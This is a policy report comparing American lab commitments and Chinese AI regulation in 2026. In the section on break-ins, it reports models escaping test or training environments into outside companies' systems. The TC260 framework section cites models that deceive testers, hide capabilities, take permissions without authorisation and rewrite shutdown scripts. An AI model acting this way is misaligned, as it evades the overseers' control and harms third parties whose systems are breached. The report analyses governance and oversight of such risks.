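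No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None had run uplift trials on the flagship models assessed, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The institute behind the index admits that it cannot verify what companies report or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. That probably lowers the Chinese companies' grades, since only one of the three, Z.ai, answered the survey. Small differences in grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the report still gives it a C+.

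The institute's campaigning also affects what it measures. Companies can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. But these are only two of the ten indicators in one of the six areas, so they cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### Promises to pause

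The index's most damaging finding for the American side is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest record of revisions.

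| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its general promise to pause |
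| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guaranteed full, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Most of these changes loosened a rule, and some came at a convenient time. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its new policy allowed twice as long between rounds. It also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month the standard first took effect. Anthropic had sensible reasons both times. Rushing makes tests worse, and Anthropic thought a biological attack was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many users could exploit than from an employee stealing a model. Still, a regulator would have asked for those reasons before the changes were made, and might have refused to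 allow them.

The promise to pause was much more important. In May 2025, Anthropic was still publicly promising not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with narrower ones that depend largely on what its competitors do.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were a weak basis for asking the whole industry to act. The federal government had done little about AI safety. Some safeguards required at later thresholds, such as security that could stop the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

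Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. But the old promise was never quite as firm as it sounded. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the 2024 version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI also faults Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was binding.

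GovAI nonetheless came to accept the change after an initially negative reaction. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. GovAI prefers a company that admits what it will not do, and notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It was also less worried than others about losing the promise because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on such promises, since Anthropic dropped this one before having to decide whether to honour it. An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

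OpenAI had already made its rules depend partly on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI might release a high-risk model after taking appropriate precautions, and would consider releasing one with "critical" risk if another lab had already released something similar. This is understandable, because holding back a model does less good when the same danger is available elsewhere. But if every lab adopts such a clause, the least careful lab determines how careful the others have to be. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but a release that the clause permits would not break it.

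OpenAI faced a test of its framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. The framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company halted internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

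This is the best evidence that a voluntary rule can make a lab accept a real setback. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security incident and had other reasons to stop. In the same announcement, the company said it would revise its framework to cover training more fully, which could make the rules stronger or more flexible. Anthropic also accepted a setback when it later delayed training its next model, but no published promise required the delay. A company that pauses because its executives think it wise may decide differently when its executives or competition change.

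Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but none of the three has promised to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of this support depends on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that each side can verify.

### Break-ins during training and tests

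In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of their training environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and data. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the disclosure a publicity announcement first and an admission second. He also notes that the law is unclear, because breaking into a computer is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

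Other AI executives wanted to know much more about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers but had given no date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it. On 18 August the company was still promising the report "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and the Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

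American experts can fairly cite these disclosures to show that the labs have people who investigate such failures, and that the companies will publish findings that make their own products look dangerous. Anthropic judged Claude more harshly than it needed to if it had only wanted to protect its reputation. But each break-in had a victim outside the lab that might have gone public anyway, so the labs were not entirely free to keep quiet.

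The incidents also exposed gaps in the programmes. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It widened its monitoring only after its models had broken into another company. A regulator would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look for this gap, though they might have missed it too.

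Disclosure is also a fairly easy test of a lab's commitment, because publishing an embarrassing report hurts a lab much less than giving up a product. A lab's disclosures are poor evidence of what it would do if it were months behind a rival and its safety team wanted to hold back a promising model. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. But one delay by a leading company doesn't show what it would do after falling well behind.

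### Resignations and dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, some people who knew the labs' safety work well said publicly that they did not trust it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

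Both had seen much more than any outside reviewer could. But people who resign may not be typical of a company's staff, and confidentiality often keeps them from publishing their evidence. OpenAI's training pause in August supports its claim that it sometimes slows down, but the pause doesn't address a complaint about culture.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If many left, the labs would lose the employees most likely to object when an executive wants to loosen a safety framework. Bengio's advice makes sense only if those employees have little influence inside the labs. The decisions to restrict Mythos Preview and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggest they have some influence.

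The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

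Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have legitimate secrets and still enforce its rules more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already found that OpenAI's record on whistleblowing did not match its written policy, and made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

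The dispute matters beyond OpenAI because outside evaluation depends on lab employees speaking frankly to the evaluators. If employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR, they will say less, and METR's conclusions will be less reliable. California's whistleblower protections may not help them much, because the protections cover reports to the authorities and certain managers, but not to METR.

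## What China's mandatory AI rules require

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must have a safety policy, and the government partly determines what goes into it. The company has to assess the service against an official list of risks and complete a filing with the CAC. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation. These duties come from several rules, the first of which took effect in 2022. Most of the rules concern services that people in mainland China can use, and they leave out much of the work inside an AI lab.

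### The rules in the order they took effect

The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms was the first to take effect, in March 2022. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation, explains that the regulation covers search engines and online shops as well as news and video feeds. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must offer a mode for children. Sheehan notes that platforms must also adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect the government's priorities. If a service can shape public opinion, its provider must enter the algorithm in the national registry, which publishes a shortened version of each entry.

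The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. They apply to tools that generate or alter text, speech, music, images or video. Both the companies that run these services and those that supply the underlying technology must file. Users must register under their real names, and synthetic content that might mislead people must carry a conspicuous label.

The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which have applied since 15 August 2023. According to the English text in AGORA, an online database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), a company that offers a chatbot counts as the producer of what the chatbot writes. If the company discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also train its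 models on lawfully obtained data, and explain that data and its algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text, images, audio or video must generally add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that online platforms can check for. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, records a crackdown in February 2026 on false information spread without AI labels.

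The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new Article 20 that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, points out that the article creates no binding duties for developers. A Chinese expert who cites the amendment as a law regulating AI therefore overstates its effect, although older parts of the law do bind AI companies.

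The most recent rules, on AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), they cover services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", but not tutoring bots or productivity assistants. A provider must step in when a user seems to be at serious risk, for example of suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. No company may offer a virtual partner or virtual family member to a minor, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service.

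The CAC often softens its rules between draft and final text. The 2023 draft on generative AI required both training data and answers to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The final version only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The CAC also dropped a requirement from its draft on AI companions that companies have a human take over a conversation when a user was in danger. Chinese regulators can issue binding rules quickly, but they seem to listen when companies tell them a rule is unworkable.

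### Taking a chatbot through filing

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They don't define this phrase, but a text chatbot that answers questions on any subject would almost certainly count. A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to launch such a chatbot using a model it trained itself applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the CAC. If it had built the chatbot on another company's filed model, it would only have to register the chatbot locally.

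The detailed tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below are from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and the start-up needs a minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions for many of these risks.

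| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | No minimum | 20 |
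| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers | No minimum | 20 |

The start-up begins with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open-source dataset, it takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups in the table, it may not use that source. It samples the data again after collecting it and applies the same limit. It also needs several sources for each language and must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio.

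Next the start-up filters all of its data and checks how well the filter worked. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of those items must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad ones. Software also checks at least a tenth of the dataset, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

The start-up also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so it can choose how to distribute most of the keywords. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month.

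Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test when the chatbot refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in one set, which cover the political and discrimination risks, and answer those in the other, many of which are about sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The chatbot has the harder task of discussing the political system without saying anything the authorities forbid.

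The assessment draws random samples from these sets.

| What the assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
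| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. A model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, which seems lenient for a system built to control information, but the finished service must also screen what users type, using keywords or classifiers, and suspend people who keep entering forbidden material. The mark also gives every risk the same weight. A slur about someone's home region counts as much as a call to overthrow the state, though officials are unlikely to consider them equally serious.

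A company that runs its own assessment also writes most of the questions, so it could make the test easier than it looks from the numbers. Outside assessors can also use the standard, which would help if they brought their own questions.

After launch, the start-up must employ enough people to monitor the service, handle complaints and keep up with changes in national policy. It must reassess the model after every important update. Users must be able to stop the start-up from training on their conversations, and the standard suggests that this should take no more than four clicks. The chatbot must show its model's name and filing number somewhere prominent or on its product page. The CAC reminded companies of this in its latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

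### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, but it supplies the pass mark for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require without specifying one. According to its introduction, it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". A company could in principle devise a different assessment, but it would have to persuade officials that its method was as good as the government's. Few start-ups would want to risk that delay while a competitor was launching.

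App stores give companies another reason to comply. Huawei's store now checks whether generative AI apps have completed their filing and whether they label their output, Xinhua reported in July 2026. An unfiled chatbot can therefore lose access to customers before any regulator punishes it.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax are among the organisations that drafted the standard. They have an interest in tests they can pass, but they also know better than most officials what a test can measure.

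CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Enforcement seems most likely to fail for the parts that depend on a company's internal records. An official can put 300 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, but would need much longer to check whether the company dropped every source with more than 5% bad material.

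The standards can also be hard to obtain. CSET (2025) surveyed its translations of Chinese AI standards and found that the authorities often publish the full text months late. The authorities finalised two companion standards, on data annotation and training data, in April 2025, but by 19 December CSET had still not found a public copy of either. Large companies that help write the standards presumably know what is in them, but small companies and foreign governments trying to understand Chinese rules are at a disadvantage.

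### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities or other bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without filing anything under them. Zou and Zhang, academics in Sydney and Beijing, say the measures are meant to reduce the risks of public-facing services, particularly content risks. The reporting duties in California's SB 53, by contrast, extend to internal use.

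Chinese research is still subject to some regulation despite the exemption. Ethics review measures that ten government bodies issued on 2 April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees must review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualifier. A lab may hire a service centre to do the review, but the same centre cannot carry out both reviews of one project. According to AI Safety in China, the effect of the measures will depend on details that the authorities have yet to settle, including how reviewers should assess risk.

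The rules also have a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In an article for *Science* that AI Safety in China summarised in 2025, leading Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote that Chinese rules focus on service providers and exempt the open-sourcing of models. Publishing a model's weights does not in itself provide a service that answers questions. Anyone in China who builds a public chatbot on those weights must file or register it, but someone who runs the model on a private computer has nothing to file.

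In practice the gap is narrower for a company that also runs a chatbot on the same model, because the chatbot has to go through filing and the tests apply to the model's unfiltered output. It is much wider for a lab that publishes weights and offers no service, and for anyone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards. The experts who wrote in *Science* mostly praised the exemption for encouraging innovation, but they also acknowledged that people could misuse open models in extremely dangerous ways, and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They are among the people closest to Chinese AI legislation, so the gap is not just a claim by American critics.

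### Filings, takedowns and penalties

The number of filings has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the CAC counted 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions that run on filed models. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October alone. Foreign companies also file. Yicai reported in November that Apple had completed its filing to bring Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in China.

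These figures show that many companies go through the procedure, but not how demanding it is, because the CAC's notice omits the number of services rejected. Two filings a day could mean that officials have become efficient at a serious review, or that they approve most filings that are properly completed.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own; violations are penalised under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. For a company that depends on one chatbot for its revenue, a suspension would be far worse than the $1 million fine that a large American lab might face in California. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

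Much of the visible enforcement in 2026 came from one campaign against "chaos" in AI applications, which the CAC began in April. Its first phase targeted companies that had failed to file their models, filtered content poorly or left out labels. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and about 26,000 accounts. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets, so open publication does not always prevent enforcement.

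The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Not all of these products had skipped filing, and a single platform can host thousands of small agents. Still, the comparison suggests that many products had been online for some time in breach of at least one rule.

In the second phase, officials removed another 5.61 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, Xinhua reported in September. The CAC published seven groups of sample cases. Six concern people who posted AI-generated content such as fake disaster footage or vulgar rewrites of *Journey to the West*. Only the seventh concerns AI products themselves, mainly sites whose chatbots produced pornographic material. The CAC partly masked the offenders' names and did not give the amount of any fine. It mentioned the largest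 chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, only to say that their companies had tightened controls.

Critics of Chinese regulation have long complained that officials enforce rules in bursts. The AI campaign partly fits this description. A company that launched an unfiled chatbot in 2025 might have gone unnoticed until the following April, then lost the chatbot within weeks. But the CAC processes filings all year, and several measures that came out of the campaign, such as Huawei's app store checks, could outlast it.

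Enforcement also varies between provinces. Zhejiang's officials examined models' ability to filter content and the safety of their training data, and ordered repeated tests after corrections. Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints. Beijing combined regular patrols with automated screening and companies' own checks. The start-up in Hangzhou, Zhejiang, may therefore face harder questions about its data than a similar company in Nanjing, Jiangsu, even though the same national rules apply in both cities.

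### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would add them to a national catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. The final list has not taken effect, but exporters must already register the listed technologies before sending them abroad.

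According to Rong Zhihui's article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) in the magazine South Reviews, the Chinese draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. California uses the same training threshold, but for a different purpose. Under the Chinese draft, a company that passes it would mainly face limits on selling or licensing its technology to foreigners.

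Some of the draft concerns safety, since the prohibited list includes AI that writes malicious code and the restricted list includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. But most of it seems designed to keep valuable technology Chinese. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026 based on a foreign investment review.

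The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese chatbots through an app, a website or a programming interface, and it exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so its technology would be restricted. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also above the limit, but Rong expects the open version to be exempt. This would be odd as a safety measure, because a company would need permission to install a closed model on a foreign customer's servers, while anyone in the world could download an equally capable open one. The exemption might not cover the first release of a new open model. AsiaOne reported in October that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which implies that some would still need a licence.

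## Whether Chinese rules and labs address catastrophic risk

The tests in the Chinese filing procedure have no category for weapons or loss of control, so a chatbot could pass them even if it were good at helping someone grow a pathogen. Chinese companies probably do more work on content safety than American ones because they have more legal duties, but that doesn't mean they do more about catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic risk since 2024 but have turned very little of it into mandatory rules.

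### Two accounts of the same conference

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo, both fellows at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, came back with different impressions.

Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical, biological or nuclear misuse received little attention, and loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". If Graylin is right, binding rules do not increase every kind of safety work, because a company that treats safety as compliance does only what the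 rules require.

Triolo was more impressed. President Xi Jinping had opened the conference with a speech partly about AI safety, and a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks foreigners wasted time asking where China's AI safety institute was. Beijing had chosen to spread the work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies, and by 2026 this network was maturing quickly.

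The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin mostly describes companies and regulators while Triolo mostly describes research institutes. Chinese safety research is growing. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot don't have to read what they publish.

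Graylin's contacts are unnamed, and people at a trade fair may tell an American visitor what suits them. But lab staff had little reason to play down their own commitment to safety to a foreigner, so this part of Graylin's account is more believable.

### The official frameworks

The strongest evidence that Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published it in September 2024, under the guidance of the CAC, and has issued a new version every September since.

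| Version | Published | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement; models have broken out of tests |

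Version 2.0 substantially rewrote the framework, in terms an American safety researcher would recognise. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the rewrite as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing an AI system throughout its life. TC260 explained in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

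The acknowledgements in version 2.0 of the framework list many of China's leading specialists in AI policy and testing, along with companies including Alibaba and Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie thinks the framework may become a foundation for later policy. Some of the companies that would have to follow any future rule on loss of control have therefore already helped describe the problem.

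But no company has to follow the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules after regulating generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, so it is still willing to do so when it considers a problem urgent. Those 2026 rules address emotional dependence and the protection of children, which are real problems, but the CAC left biological weapons and loss of control to the voluntary framework.

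TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework contains the most specific official Chinese account so far of how models misbehave, covering models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide what they can do or refuse instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that rewrote the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that escaped a test environment and entered real outside systems. The passage names no company, but its description closely fits the American break-ins of the summer. An appendix of about nine pages covers managing the risks of AI agents.

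On catastrophic risk, TC260 only calls for active research into norms that everyone could agree on. Its framework lists a much wider range of dangers than an American lab would, and many of them are not catastrophic. Hallucinations, biased training data and illegal output appear in the same classification as autonomous cyber attacks. Export controls are also included, because "certain countries" might cut off the supply of chips and software. All of these are matters of *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

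### From frameworks to standards for agents

TC260's standards could affect companies more than its frameworks do, because regulators can use the standards to judge filings. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

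The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary and included agent safety, guardrails, data protection and chatbots with human-like personalities. None was specifically about weapons or loss of control, though work on agents could help with the latter.

Agents had become an urgent concern because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year. Officials worried that it would leak data, misread users' intentions or install malicious plug-ins. The Ministry of State Security issued guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which soon trended on one social network with more than a million views. Chinese officials can evidently act quickly on a risk that users already face, but a rule about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is harder to get through any bureaucracy.

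In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which The Straits Times describes as the start of turning general principles into more specific rules. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This probably refers more to an agent deleting a company's files than to an AI system seeking power, but being able to reliably prevent the first kind of failure would help a company prevent the second.

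Other official work deals with more everyday problems. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led project to test models for faults such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### What Xi's statements change

At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to the risks of AI and said it should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point about human control in Washington in September. Chinese officials take their priorities from speeches like these, so regulators and researchers will find it easier to argue for money and staff to work on loss of control.

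Xi's words do not mean that the Chinese government shares American safety researchers' fears. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development, the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that a very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*).

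China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risk but argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a good reason not to copy China's content rules. It has little bearing on whether a Chinese test can tell if a model will help with biological weapons, since supporters and opponents of censorship would both want the model to refuse.

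Some Chinese scholars want much firmer laws. Two groups that draft proposals for a national AI statute raised extreme risks in early 2026. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess their most general models for failures that could lead to a catastrophe. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University would create a permanent centre to assess open-source models, and they point out that China lacks adequate ways to assess these models or track their spread. Concordia AI considers it uncertain whether any of these proposals will become law. The proposals are also good evidence that the current rules do not contain such duties.

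### What Chinese companies promised

The main Chinese promises on catastrophic risk are voluntary, as the American ones were before California acted. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Tencent, made safety commitments through an industry alliance that is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The government was therefore closely involved, but the commitments have no legal force. Companies renewed them in Shanghai in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, though DeepSeek did not take part in the renewal. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety.

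Outsiders can see little of what followed. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published result to only 31 of them. Just nine models had results available by launch day, when the results would have been most useful to customers.

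The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. The average of 95 models per company must include many minor versions, and some of the models came out years before the companies promised anything. Companies may also test privately, and their filings go to the government. Even so, nine results by launch day is very few. These companies compete for customers around the world, and one that had tested its best model for help with biological weapons and got a reassuring result would have good commercial reasons to publish it.

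The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that American labs publish more than Chinese ones, but it criticises the American frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides.

Chinese companies started to do more about safety in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, new limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and a safety department at ByteDance. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a side issue. Although DeepSeek had dropped out of the renewed commitments, it paid for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro model and let the assessors publish their findings.

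### Shanghai AI Lab and the CnAISDA network

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework is closer to the safety frameworks of American labs than to anything the Chinese government has issued. It covers seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, and models that copy themselves. Each area has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks unacceptable risk. Models below the yellow line are suitable for routine use. Models that cross only the yellow line need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and models that cross the red line should not be developed or released any further.

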